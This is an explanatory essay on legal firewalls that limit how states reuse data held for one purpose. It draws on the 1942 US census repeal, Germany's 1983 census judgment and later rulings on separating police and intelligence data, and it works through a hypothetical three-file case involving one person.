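# Legal firewalls between state data holdings and AI-enabled enforcement

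## What a legal firewall is and where it can stand

A legal firewall is a rule that stops one part of the state from acting against people with data that another part holds for a different purpose. Such a rule might bar a statistical office from showing a census form to a prosecutor, or a clinic from reporting its patients to the immigration police. Governments hold records on almost everyone they govern, including tax returns, benefit claims, school and health files, census answers and police reports. Officials collected most of this data for one purpose, often by legally requiring people to answer or by promising them secrecy.

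Most firewalls rest on a wider principle, purpose limitation: an authority may use data only for the purpose for which it collected the data, unless a law permits another use. In 1973, an American advisory committee proposed an early version in the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, under which people would have a way to stop information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Any use outside the original purpose is a change of purpose and needs its own legal basis. Data separation is the practice of keeping records apart by agency, system or access right so that nobody can freely combine them. It can exist without a firewall, since two agencies may run separate computers and still be free to send each other whatever they like. A firewall can also protect a single shared database, through strict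 rules about who can search it and why.

The term "firewall" is most common in migration policy. *General Policy Recommendation No. 16* (2016), issued by the Council of Europe's commission against racism (ECRI), asks governments to bar schools, hospitals, landlords and labour inspectors from passing data on suspected irregular migrants to immigration authorities for enforcement. The recommendation is not binding, but it is unusually specific about where a barrier could go, which makes it useful well beyond migration.

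### One person, three files

In a hypothetical case, the tax office has Anna Weber's address. The welfare office has her housing benefit claim, which states that she lives alone. The police have a statement she gave after a burglary next door, in which she mentions that her brother, who has been staying with her since spring, heard the glass break.

Each of the three files reveals little by itself, but together they suggest that Anna has misreported her household. If her brother has no residence permit, the immigration police can also use them to find him. In its judgment on that year's census, the German Federal Constitutional Court (1983) made the general point that no piece of personal data is insignificant once computers can link records. A rule could prevent this combined effect at four points.

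The earliest place a firewall can stand is at collection. A rule could require the police to record only what bears on the burglary, so that the brother never enters the file. ECRI wants schools and health services to enrol people without demanding immigration papers that irregular migrants cannot obtain. A barrier at this stage is the hardest for a later government to undo, because there are no records to hand over. The gravest evidence for limiting collection comes from the occupied Netherlands. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) recounts that Dutch officials had completed a "cradle to grave" population register before the German invasion, and that by early 1941 the head of the registration office had adapted it into special registers of Jews and Roma. Seventy-three percent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 percent of the Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France.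 Those countries differed in many ways besides their record-keeping, so a comparison within the Netherlands is more telling. Jewish refugees there from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and the best explanation Seltzer and Anderson can find is that the refugees avoided registration. Still, a state has to collect some data. The welfare office cannot work out what to pay Anna without asking who lives with her.

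A firewall can also block the transfer of data. The police and the welfare office may each keep a file, but the law forbids them to exchange the data. ECRI would allow service providers to share data with immigration authorities only in exceptional circumstances that a statute defines and a court can review. Such bans have to be explicit because agencies commonly owe each other general administrative help. The German court required that protection against use for other purposes also apply to requests for such help.

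A rule can also apply at the point of analysis, when an official already has access to the records. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* (2013) accepted the general structure of a joint counter-terrorism database on the terms that its main function was to help security agencies find out whom to ask for information, and that they could use its contents for operational measures only in acute and exceptional emergencies. A comparable rule in Anna's case might let a detective look up whether another agency has a file on her, but not search all witness statements for people with undeclared lodgers.

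The last place a firewall can stand is at the point of action, when the link exists and an official has seen it, but the law restricts what may follow. *Discussion*, by Anderson and Seltzer, quotes the American census law of 1929, which provided that information could never be used "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information ...". ECRI proposes banning immigration enforcement at or right beside schools, health facilities, food banks and religious establishments. A milder rule would require the welfare office to hear Anna's explanation before it cuts her benefit. Barriers at this stage come late, and they depend on someone being able to show where the official's knowledge came from.

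### Law, technology and effort

The barriers so far are statutes and constitutional rights, which differ in how easily a government can remove them. A parliamentary majority can repeal an ordinary statute, but Germany's constitutional right to informational self-determination also binds the legislature. This right lets people decide, in principle, whether their own data is disclosed and how it is used.

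Technical barriers are built into the computer systems that hold the data. Separate systems keep files on different computers, and access rights determine which officials can open which records. Labels attached to each record show its purpose, so that software can block a query that does not fit. These controls stop careless or curious officials whom a statute alone would catch only afterwards, if at all. But an administrator can change a permission in an afternoon if a minister orders it and no law forbids it.

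Destroying data or removing names from it is different because, if done properly, no order can reverse it. The German court therefore required statisticians to anonymise census data as early as possible and to delete the names, addresses and numbers that would let someone undo the anonymisation. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, repeat a colleague's story about Ethelbert Stewart, the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics in the 1920s. When a congressional chairman threatened to subpoena confidential data on car manufacturers, Stewart is said to have replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first."

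The work involved was also a barrier, though nobody designed it as one. The American committee of 1973 remarked that assembling dossiers from scattered systems was technically harder than most laymen realised. In Anna's case, an official would have had to find the burglary file, read the statement, notice the brother and think of the benefit claim. AI systems can read free text in bulk, match records that share no common number and pursue many such connections at once. Where a government has both the files and these systems, the difficulty of connecting records protects people less, and more depends on legal rules and the technical controls that enforce them.

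### Why states build these barriers, and why they lower them

The oldest argument for firewalls is that they encourage honest answers. Anderson, a historian, and Seltzer, a statistician, trace American statistical confidentiality to the late nineteenth century, when officials wanted businesses to fill in questionnaires fully and knew they would hesitate if regulators, tax collectors or competitors could read the replies. President Taft extended the promise to the public in his 1910 census proclamation, which declared that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army or jury service, or the enforcement of any law, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. The same reasoning applies to tax returns and to Anna's witness statement. If her brother loses his home because of her remark about the burglary, she may say she saw nothing the next time she is asked.

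Another argument is that an authority that can see every file has the power to put pressure on people who have done nothing unlawful. The German court also warned that people who expect to be watched may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' initiative. For similar reasons, German constitutional law keeps police and intelligence data apart in principle.

Reusing data also causes errors, because data collected for one purpose has gaps that do not matter until someone uses it for another. A recent British case shows both this problem and the savings that tempt governments to share data. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax agency, also pays Child Benefit, and it had no reliable way of noticing when a claimant moved abroad. The Home Office had airline data. The Digital Economy Act provided the legal gateway for matching that data with Child Benefit records, on condition that HMRC ran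 a pilot first. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened next.

During the pilot in 2024, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone, and dropped claimants who evidently still had a job in Britain. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. But the airline data recorded intentions to travel, including trips that people later cancelled. It also missed the return of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and over the land border. Of the matches HMRC investigated, 38 percent involved ineligible claimants. Another 59 percent involved claimants who were either eligible or dropped through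 payroll checks.

HMRC nonetheless put its gross savings from these enquiries at £60 million, and the auditors urged it to keep trying new methods. That verdict seems fair, since the transfer was lawful and the fraud and error were real. The protection failed at the point of action, and HMRC later made changes there. From March 2026 it restored the early payroll check and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped their payments.

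One reason to lower a barrier is to combat fraud. Another, in security work, is to avoid missing a warning because one agency has a name, another has an address, and neither knows what the other has. Germany created its joint counter-terrorism database to address this kind of problem.

A persistent complaint about firewalls is that they make agencies duplicate work. Harold Smith, the American budget director, wrote in November 1942 that strict secrecy had forced agencies to collect the same business information again. Anderson and Seltzer record that the Federal Trade Commission was still making much the same complaint about the Census Bureau in 1953. Smith had a point, since the duplication burdened businesses as well. But a gateway opened for convenience also attracts enforcement agencies. Smith was defending a 1942 law that the Justice Department later invoked to demand company data for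 antitrust cases.

### How the United States lifted census confidentiality in 1942

The 1929 census law had barriers at two of the four points. Only sworn census employees could examine individual returns, and nobody could use the answers to a person's detriment. These barriers largely held for a decade. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover complained that the Census Bureau had repeatedly and absolutely refused his requests for information on people under investigation, including one Japanese American.

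In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed changing the law to give themselves access to individual census returns. Anderson and Seltzer have reconstructed the campaign from the archives. William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the plan early in 1940, partly because it feared people would not answer that year's census and partly because an election was coming. A year later it forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, began pushing for the change within days. A bill passed the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt asked for an executive order instead, failed to get one, and then had an amendment added to the Second War Powers bill. Newspapers reported at the time that officials wanted the data to find Japanese Americans who had escaped the evacuation of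 the West Coast.

The Act took effect on 27 March 1942, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights* page. Section 1402 let the Secretary of Commerce give any census record to any government agency whose head requested it in writing for use in conducting the war.

Much of the damage did not depend on the repeal, because the 1929 law protected individual returns but not statistical tables. In January 1942 the Bureau's advisory committee was already discussing the release of small-area tables on Japanese Americans to military intelligence. Tables by city block or district helped the army plan the forced removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, explained in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make The Japanese American Internment Possible* that the tables identified no individual but showed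 which blocks to go to. Anderson and Seltzer use the term "meso data" for figures covering areas so small that someone can use them to physically locate a group.

Whether the Bureau also gave up names was disputed for decades. In 2006 Anderson and Seltzer still considered the question unresolved. Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes the memos they produced the following year from the Commerce Department's files. On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Bureau complied within seven days. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007). The Secret Service wanted it for an inquiry into threats against President Roosevelt, though the man whose remark had prompted the alarm was already in a mental hospital.

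Seltzer reasonably inferred from the speed of the reply that officials had used this route before, but the memos do not show the Bureau handing over Japanese Americans' names anywhere outside Washington. The disclosure they do show was legal at the time. Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again.

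## The 1983 German census judgment

In 1983 West Germany gave census secrecy the constitutional basis that the American promise had lacked. The dispute began with a census law that parliament had passed unanimously the year before. The legal scholar Marion Albers (2024), in *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz*, ranks the campaign to boycott the census among the largest protest movements in the history of the Federal Republic. One of its slogans was "My data belong to me". More than a thousand constitutional complaints reached the Federal Constitutional Court. Albers attributes the anger partly to unease about the files of the police, the domestic intelligence service and the credit bureau SCHUFA, which faced few rules on how they used them.

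The Federal Constitutional Court first intervened on 13 April 1983 (Deutschlandmuseum, *Stop the census! Badge*), and the census planned for that spring did not take place. The court issued its main ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), after a two-day hearing in October.

### What the Act demanded and where the answers could go

Residents had to answer the census or pay a fine, and a legal challenge did not suspend the duty to answer. The form covered name, address, date of birth, marital status, religion and nationality, as well as sources of income, education, occupation and the journey to work. It also covered the heating and rent of the home. People in prisons and other institutions had to state whether they were inmates or staff.

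Section 9 settled who could receive individual answers from the census.

| Subsection | Recipient | Data | Permitted use | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | Municipal civil registers | Basic personal details, including name and address | Correcting the register | Void |
| 9(2) | Highest federal and state authorities, and public or private bodies they designated | Individual answers without names | Whatever the authorities' lawful functions required | Void |
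| 9(3) | Municipalities and their associations | Individual answers without names or religion | Planning, surveying and environmental protection | Void |
| 9(4) | Public officials and people of equivalent status | Individual answers without names, addresses or religion | Science | Upheld |

Subsection 2 removed names but left addresses, so a recipient could easily have worked out whose answers they were. Subsection 1 barred anyone from using the information for measures against the person concerned, a safeguard much like the one in the American law of 1929.

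That clause would have given Anna Weber little protection. If the census showed her brother living in her flat, the municipality could have added him to the civil register, which is arguably not a measure against anyone. But registration offices had to share their entries with other authorities. The court objected to this sharing because nobody could foresee which bodies would use the data or why.

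### From linked files to a constitutional right

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains no express right to informational self-determination. It protects human dignity and the free development of personality, from which the court had earlier derived a right to respect for privacy. That right covered medical files and secret tape recordings, among other things (Albers 2026, *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*). Critics objected that what counts as private depends on who is seeking the information, and that the need for protection comes mainly from how someone uses information, whatever its origin.

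*A landmark judgment turns 40* (2023), an anniversary note from the German association of data protection officers (BvD), traces the term "informational self-determination" to a 1971 expert report by Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues. Their version concerned a person's decision to disclose information. The court extended it to the later use of the data, and without that extension the right could not support a firewall.

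The judges began with how computers had changed record-keeping. Officials had once compiled files by hand, but a computer could store personal details indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds from any distance and compare them with other collections. This made it possible to assemble a "practically complete" profile of a person who had no adequate control over its accuracy or use.

The court then described what lawyers now call the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful conduct because they fear what may follow if someone records it. The court reasoned that people who cannot judge what others know about them cannot plan or decide freely. If they expect the authorities to record unconventional behaviour and keep the record, they will try not to attract attention. The court counted this as a loss to the public as well as to the individual, since a democracy depends on citizens who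 take part.

Because linking can make even trivial data significant, the court assessed a demand for data by its purpose and by how the answers could be linked and used. Albers concludes that every step in processing personal data is, in principle, an interference, meaning a state act that limits a fundamental right. Each step therefore needs either the person's consent or a legal basis that satisfies the constitution.

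### The conditions for using personal data

The right holds only "in principle". The court denied that anyone has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also mirrors social reality and does not belong to that person alone. Parliament may restrict the right to serve an overriding public interest, but only through a statute that makes clear to citizens when the restriction applies and how far it goes. The restriction must also be proportionate: suitable for its purpose, necessary, and no more burdensome than that purpose justifies.

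The court set further requirements for data that officials use in individual form, such as tax or benefit records. The statute must define the purpose precisely for each subject area, and authorities may collect only what that purpose requires. They may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes not yet defined. The law must prohibit sharing the data or using it for other purposes, including through administrative assistance between authorities. Authorities must notify people, give them information about the data and delete it under set rules. Because citizens cannot see what happens inside a computer system, the court also called for independent data protection officers who could step in before harm occurred.

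Albers points out that the outcome of the case did not depend on these requirements, since it concerned statistics. The requirements still had a much wider effect on German law than the rules for censuses did.

A legislature can still let two agencies share data for a new purpose if the statute meets the conditions. For police and intelligence data, the court later added the test of hypothetical re-collection, under which an authority must be able to lawfully collect the data again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose. The right is therefore better at stopping an agency from reusing files on its own initiative than at stopping a determined parliamentary majority, though that majority has to set out the new purpose in a law that people can challenge.

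### Why statistics follow different rules

A census cannot meet the demand for a precise purpose. The government had argued that planners, employers, unions and researchers all relied on the results, and Bavaria alone had counted more than a hundred legal provisions that referred to population figures. The court accepted that the state must gather statistics for tasks it cannot yet foresee, or else face social change "utterly unprepared". Strictly limiting the purpose or banning the state from passing on the results would defeat the point of a census.

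The court compensated for this freedom by separating statistics from administration. Census staff must keep identifiable answers secret from the moment of collection, and the scheme requires early anonymisation and deletion of identifiers. Other public bodies may have the data once it is anonymous or in the form of statistical results. Before then, a statute may allow a transfer only to a recipient that will process the answers statistically and protect them as strictly as the statistical office does, so officials cannot have identifiable answers for ordinary administrative work. Parliament must also consider whether a question could brand people, for example as addicts or convicts, and whether anonymous collection would serve equally well. The court added the practical argument behind President Taft's proclamation, that secrecy encourages honest answers, and the boycott gave the judges a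 current example.

The 1983 judgment prevents an individual's census answers from passing into administrative files, but statisticians may still use administrative data. Albers reports that for the 2011 and 2022 censuses, they drew partly on civil registers and on records held by federal authorities.

### What fell and what survived

The court declared section 9(1) to (3) void. It struck down subsection 1 because the provision combined two incompatible purposes: gathering statistics, which requires frank answers, and correcting register entries about particular people. Citizens also could not tell from the law how their answers would be used. The ban on measures against the individual could not fix these problems. The court rejected subsections 2 and 3 mainly because they did not make clear whether recipients could use the data for administration or only for statistics. It upheld subsection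 4 because researchers are generally not interested in individuals' identities and would have received neither names nor addresses.

The court also upheld most of the census, including the duty to answer. Its list of approved provisions covers every group of questions except the one about inmates and staff of institutions. The court found that the answers would not produce personality profiles, but said it would judge differently if officials could link the answers to other authorities' records or if the state introduced a uniform personal identifier. It also accepted that neither sample surveys nor existing registers could yet replace a full count, and told the legislature to keep reviewing that assumption.

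The approval came with conditions. Parliament had to ensure that people received written notice of their rights and knew which answers were voluntary. It could not leave the deletion of names and addresses entirely to officials' discretion, and it had to keep census takers from working in the immediate neighbourhood of their homes. *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung*, by the Swiss legal scholar Florent Thouvenin, overstates the result by saying that the court held the entire Act unconstitutional.

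### Does the right promise too much?

Hans Peter Bull was West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner, from 1978 to 1983, and later interior minister of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. In *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2009), he argued that the court's construction of the right had created considerable problems. He expanded on this in *Sinn und Unsinn des Datenschutzes* (2015), arguing that nobody can control all the information that exists about them, because people cannot talk to each other without also talking about third parties. In his view, rules based on such control burden everyday communication with duties to notify, document and justify. He would prefer a standard of fair and respectful handling that weighs one person's rights against another's.

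This is a good argument about private conversation, but it has less force against firewalls. Bull accepts that public authorities and companies have to put up with such restrictions. One of Bull's examples supports purpose limitation. A police officer may file someone as a "contact person", and a colleague who later retrieves the entry may take the term to mean something different.

Albers makes a related criticism but does not want less protection. Albers thinks the court modelled the right too closely on property, as if data were an object that people could hold or pass on unchanged. Information acquires its meaning when someone interprets it. Anna's remark about her brother was a detail about a burglary until a benefits officer read it and gave it a different meaning, so a right to control the words does not fully describe what goes wrong.

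The court has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In 1999 it held that people have no right to appear to others only as they see themselves. In 2019 it decided that, between private parties, the right gives people a say in how others use their data but no general control over it. The right remains broader against the state, but its limits have become less certain. In a 2006 case on police dragnet searches, the court left open whether the right protects everyone whose data a computer checks and immediately deletes when it finds no match.

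Thouvenin's main objection is that self-determination is largely an illusion when the state processes data, because Swiss federal bodies do so under rules that have little to do with individual choice. Anna has little choice either, since she cannot get housing benefit without saying who lives with her. But the German court never promised her a veto. She has a right to have the state justify each use of her answers, and "self-determination" is a poor description of that right.

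The legal scholar Ralf Poscher argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection* that AI systems cannot provide the transparency that the traditional right demands. He proposes giving up the idea of an independent right to data protection and relying on other fundamental rights, such as liberty and equality. A challenger would then have to identify the freedom or equal treatment at stake, whereas under the 1983 approach the processing itself requires justification. The 1983 approach is easier to invoke for people who do not know what a system has inferred about them. The court still applied it in its 2023 judgment on police software that links stored records.

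### How much evidence the chilling effect needs

*Arguing with chilling effects* (2017), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, summarises Julian Staben's doctoral thesis, which compares how the German court and the US Supreme Court use arguments about chilling effects. Courts know how to question witnesses and evaluate documents, but Staben finds that they have no suitable method for establishing facts about society at large, so judges negotiate a shared picture from their personal assumptions. Staben would adjust the required proof according to what researchers can measure, what resources the court has, whether parliament is better placed to find the facts, and how much the outcome depends on those facts. Staben thinks a court that bases constitutional standards on presumed chilling effects should usually have sound and reproducible evidence.

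Hornung, Gutjahr and colleagues defend the court's concern, arguing that if people adapt their behaviour because they expect surveillance, others increasingly determine how they live. They add that this risk grows as more systems and parties connect. Their argument explains why a chilling effect would matter, but it does not measure how often one occurs.

The boycott was more concrete evidence, since many people refused to cooperate with a state survey they distrusted. It supports the argument for statistical secrecy much better than it supports the claim that people will stay away from demonstrations. The ruling on section 9 could therefore stand even if the chilling effect turned out to be small, but the breadth of the new right depends more heavily on that effect.

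Bull thinks the underlying fear is mistaken. In March 2010 the court struck down a law on the mass storage of telecommunications data. Kutscha (2010), in *Bulliges zur Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, quotes an editorial in which Bull accused the judges of restricting legitimate state activity because of "unfounded" fears, and of casting doubt on whether other state bodies obey the law. Kutscha, a professor of administrative law, replied that constitutional courts exist because of that doubt, and that many rulings against the state have justified it.

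Ten years later, in *Die Numerierung der Bürger*, Bull (2020) acknowledged that police officers had apparently passed private data to right-wing extremists, but he considered such abuses rare and noted that the authorities pursued them. He thought it senseless to organise a stable constitutional state as though it were a dictatorship. He argued that governments hostile to the law quickly create their own instruments, and that no data protection rule helps once politicians and officials systematically disregard legal standards. The Dutch population register is evidence against his claim that such governments create their own instruments, because the German occupiers did not have to build it.

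Yet the same essay defends what Bull calls the informational separation of powers, the principle that each public body should have access only to the information its task requires, so that no single body can gain total command over people. Bull was writing about a government plan to connect public registers through a single number for each citizen, the kind of identifier the court had warned about in 1983.

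## German rules on reusing police and intelligence data

The separation of information that Bull defends is strictest between the German police and the intelligence services. In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court required a clear and proportionate statute for any use of data for a new purpose, but it did not settle how much such a statute could allow when the data came from a wiretap or an informer. The court worked this out case by case, starting from its 2013 judgment on the joint counter-terrorism database.

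### Why police and intelligence files stay apart

Parliament created the database in 2006 for the criminal police, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, military counter-intelligence and customs investigators. When a search produced a match, the official saw basic data, such as addresses, languages and photographs, and the name of the authority that had entered them. Bank details, religion, known meeting places and other "extended" data stayed hidden until that authority released them under its ordinary transfer rules. Officials could open them directly only in urgent cases.

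The German Federal Constitutional Court explained why even this limited pooling was serious. An intelligence service looks for threats before any danger exists. It works covertly, needs few grounds to start collecting information and seldom has to tell people what it has gathered. In return, its job is to inform political leaders, and it has no police powers. The police can use force against people, so the law ties most of their powers to specific grounds, such as a danger or a suspicion of crime, and they generally work in the open. The court wrote that "the legal order does not allow for a secret police". If the police could draw freely on intelligence files, they would act on information that they could not lawfully have collected themselves.

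The court derived from this contrast the principle of separating police and intelligence data, under which the two sides may share data only in exceptional cases. A transfer that might lead to police action must serve an exceptionally significant public interest, and a statute must set out the threshold. The court also held that barriers between security agencies are a deliberate part of the constitutional order because they follow from purpose limitation, and it rejected the idea that they are a defect in how the state is organised.

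The court upheld the database itself because agencies mainly used it to find out whom to ask for information, but it rejected several details of the statute. The statute left unclear which other police authorities could join, covered people who had merely been in contact with suspects, and admitted data from wiretaps and bugged homes without restriction. Parliament had until the end of 2014 to fix these faults. The court let the complainant challenge the statute directly, without showing that the database contained his name, because he could not reliably find out whether it did.

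### The 2016 judgment as a decision procedure

In 2009 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received broad covert powers against international terrorism. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and several politicians challenged these powers. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) accepted most of them in principle but found many of the conditions too loose, including those on reusing and sharing the data collected. It also turned earlier case law into a procedure officials can follow.

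The official begins with the statute that authorised the original collection. If the same authority wants the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, the further use falls within the original purpose. The authority may then use an old record as a mere lead, without showing a new danger or suspicion. The court allowed this because investigators cannot understand terrorist structures if they must examine each item separately.

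If the authority, the task or the protected interests differ from those of the original collection, reusing the data is a change of purpose and must pass the test of hypothetical re-collection. The new purpose must be important enough to justify a measure as intrusive as the original one. The data must also provide specific grounds for further investigation, alone or together with what the authority already knows. However, the authority does not have to establish the original degree of danger again.

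The court made an exception for the two most intrusive methods, as the table shows.

| Origin of the data | Further use within the original purpose | Change of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone tap | No new threshold | Comparably weighty purpose and specific grounds for further investigation |
| Bugged home | Acute danger | Comparably weighty purpose and acute danger |
| Remote computer search | Impending danger in the individual case | Comparably weighty purpose and a sufficiently identifiable danger |

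A transfer also needs one statute that allows the sender to release the data and another that allows the recipient to receive and use it, a requirement the court called a double door. Transfers abroad count as changes of purpose too, and German authorities must first satisfy themselves that the receiving state will respect human rights and basic data protection.

### One wiretap, three later uses

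Suppose the Federal Criminal Police Office lawfully taps the phone of a man who is preparing a bomb attack. Anna Weber's brother calls him, mentions that he has been living at his sister's flat since spring, and hears that two acquaintances plan to rob a cash van at gunpoint on Friday.

Some months later the same office investigates another suspected terrorist group and wants to search the transcript for familiar names. Because the authority, the task and the protected interests are unchanged, investigators may use the transcript as a lead even if they cannot yet point to a new danger.

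The state police want to use the transcript to stop the robbery. They are a different authority with a different task, so this is a change of purpose. An armed robbery threatens people's lives, which is serious enough to justify a phone tap, and the transcript includes a day and a target. If the law allows both the office to share the data and the police to obtain it, the office may pass on the passage about the robbery.

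The welfare office would like the remark about the flat because Anna has claimed housing benefit as a person living alone. The law does not allow the transfer, even though the remark is specific and probably true. Checking a housing benefit claim is not a serious enough purpose, since the state could not lawfully tap a telephone to find out who lives with a claimant.

If a microphone hidden in the man's home had recorded the conversation, the investigators in the second terrorism case would also have had to show an acute danger, and they could not have looked through the recording for names.

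The example also shows a weakness of the test, which measures the new purpose against the intrusiveness of the original collection. Anna's statement about the burglary next door required no surveillance, and officials could ask her similar questions for many other purposes. Hypothetical re-collection therefore protects wiretap data much better than routine files. Tax and welfare records depend more on their own secrecy laws.

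### Why each record needs a label

Officials can apply these rules only if they can see where a record came from, because the rules treat information from a wiretap, a hidden microphone and a chat with a neighbour differently. Once someone has typed "brother lives at sister's flat" into a general case file, the sentence looks the same whichever source it came from.

The court has treated labelling and documentation as safeguards for purpose limitation since 1983, and it repeated the point in 2013. To apply the 2016 procedure, an official needs to know at least how the data was collected, under which statute, and which interests that statute protects. Copies, summaries and analysts' notes must also carry the label. Otherwise an authority could unintentionally bypass the rules by paraphrasing a transcript.

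### From a shared index to data mining

Parliament later allowed agencies to mine the counter-terrorism database as well as look up names in it. In this "extended use", officials search the combined records for connections that no single agency had noticed. This changed what the court had approved in 2013, because agencies could now use the database to produce new findings as well as to learn whom to ask.

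In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court held that data mining made the interference with fundamental rights more serious. Such use must protect particularly weighty legal interests and meet a sufficient threshold. The separation of police and intelligence data follows from the principle of hypothetical re-collection. The court voided the part of the provision on criminal prosecution, because the statute had not required a sufficiently well-founded suspicion, and upheld the rest. It has since set more detailed requirements for automated data analysis by the police.

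### Lower thresholds for collection, higher ones for transfer

In its April 2022 ruling on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, the court accepted that such a service may begin surveillance earlier than the police. The service need not wait for a danger as police law defines it, but it needs sufficient indications that an activity warrants observation and that the particular measure is necessary to investigate it.

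The service has this freedom because it has no power to act on what it learns, so the court set stricter conditions for sharing it. The service may give covertly gathered intelligence to the police only to protect a particularly weighty interest from a danger that is already identifiable. It may give such intelligence to prosecutors only for particularly serious crimes, and only where specific facts support the suspicion. These conditions are harder to meet than the "specific grounds for further investigation" that generally suffice when one police authority passes wiretap data to another.

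In September 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled parts of the federal domestic intelligence service's data transfer rules unconstitutional and gave parliament until the end of 2023 to replace them. The court also objected to long chains of cross-references between statutes, which make it hard to tell what an authority may do. Parliament responded with a first reform of the transfer rules, which the Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023) describes.

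The judgment of 1 October 2024 again concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office and addressed data storage, which the 2016 procedure had largely passed over. The office runs a network in which federal and state police keep data on people who have been accused of crimes. The court held that police may not store such data as a precaution merely because someone was once a suspect. They need sufficient grounds to predict that the person will be connected with future offences and that the data will help, and the law must limit how long they keep it. The court also tightened the conditions for covert surveillance of a suspect's contacts.

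### What the November 2026 reform changes

On 13 November 2026 parliament passed a much larger intelligence reform by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats supported it, the far-right AfD and the Left opposed it, and nearly all the Greens who took part abstained.

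The reform's main effect on the firewall is to make some transfers unnecessary. Until now, a domestic intelligence officer who learned of explosives in a garage had to bring in the police, and the information had to meet the threshold for transfer. Under the new law, the service may disable explosives or weapons itself in cases of special threat. Beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that it may also block data streams during a cyberattack, delete or falsify data stored for threatening purposes, feed false information to those involved and, with prior approval, secretly enter homes. If the service acts alone, it transfers no data to the police, so the limits the court set on such transfers in 2013 and 2022 do not come into play.

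Sonja Eichwede, a Social Democrat, told the Bundestag that the separation between the police and the intelligence service remains because the service may act only where the police cannot. In *Vom Aufklären zum Abwehren*, Timu (2026) accepted that the government's bill kept the two organisations separate but argued that it broke the division of their roles and powers. Timu also thinks the constitution gives the task of averting international terrorism to the Federal Criminal Police Office alone.

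Explosives are an easy case because the danger would usually justify a transfer anyway. A case where the service falsifies someone's data based on early, uncertain intelligence is more troubling. Eichwede's condition would help there only if an outsider can check whether the police could not have acted, but the service will often be the only body that knows the facts.

Görlitz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, drew a further consequence from the ministry's July draft, arguing that if an intelligence service may act, it loses its claim to start surveillance at a lower threshold than the police. Görlitz works for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group that organised the complaints against the Bavarian and Hessian intelligence laws. The argument follows closely from the court's reasoning, which makes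 it the most serious constitutional risk for the reform.

Görlitz also found that the draft's transfer rules fell short of the court's standards. For example, the draft did not classify the service's requests for information from companies as intelligence methods, so looser conditions applied when the service passed on the answers. In the final debate, the Green politician Konstantin von Notz objected that the service's power to give data to private parties was too broad.

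Data will also flow from the police to the service. The reform gives the intelligence services access to video cameras run by companies and other authorities. *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026) describes late amendments that limited the domestic service to particular Federal Police cameras instead of the whole network. The Federal Police may not let the service use their biometric recognition on the footage. This creates a firewall at the point of analysis, because the service can get the footage but not the police tool for identifying the people in it. The firewall protects less than it seems to, since beck-aktuell reports that the service may run AI-supported data analysis and compare faces with images on the internet under its own powers.

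The reform also changes how the federal and state intelligence services cooperate. They share a database of people they have watched or vetted, and Leisegang and Biselli report worries about access to it if the AfD comes to power in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. The AfD politician Christian Wirth called the reform a law against his party. He complained that it lets the federal service restrict cooperation and, in an emergency, decide on this alone, which could cut a state office off from the shared information. This power could help contain a hostile state government, though a hostile federal government could also use it against the states.

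### Are the rules too intricate to apply or audit?

Two of the eight judges who decided the 2016 case thought the court had gone too far. Justice Eichberger objected that the requirements were too detailed and rigid, and argued that reusing lawfully collected data never intrudes as deeply as the original surveillance. Justice Schluckebier warned that officials who come across evidence of another crime might have to ignore it. He also predicted that parliament would have to lengthen an already overlong statute, making it less clear.

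The majority replied that its test was looser than a strict reading of the earlier cases, since authorities need not prove the original danger again. It said that purpose limitation would mean practically nothing in security law without the requirement of a comparably weighty purpose. The wiretap example supports the majority here, because Eichberger's reasoning would make it much easier for any authority to use information from a tap that it could never have ordered.

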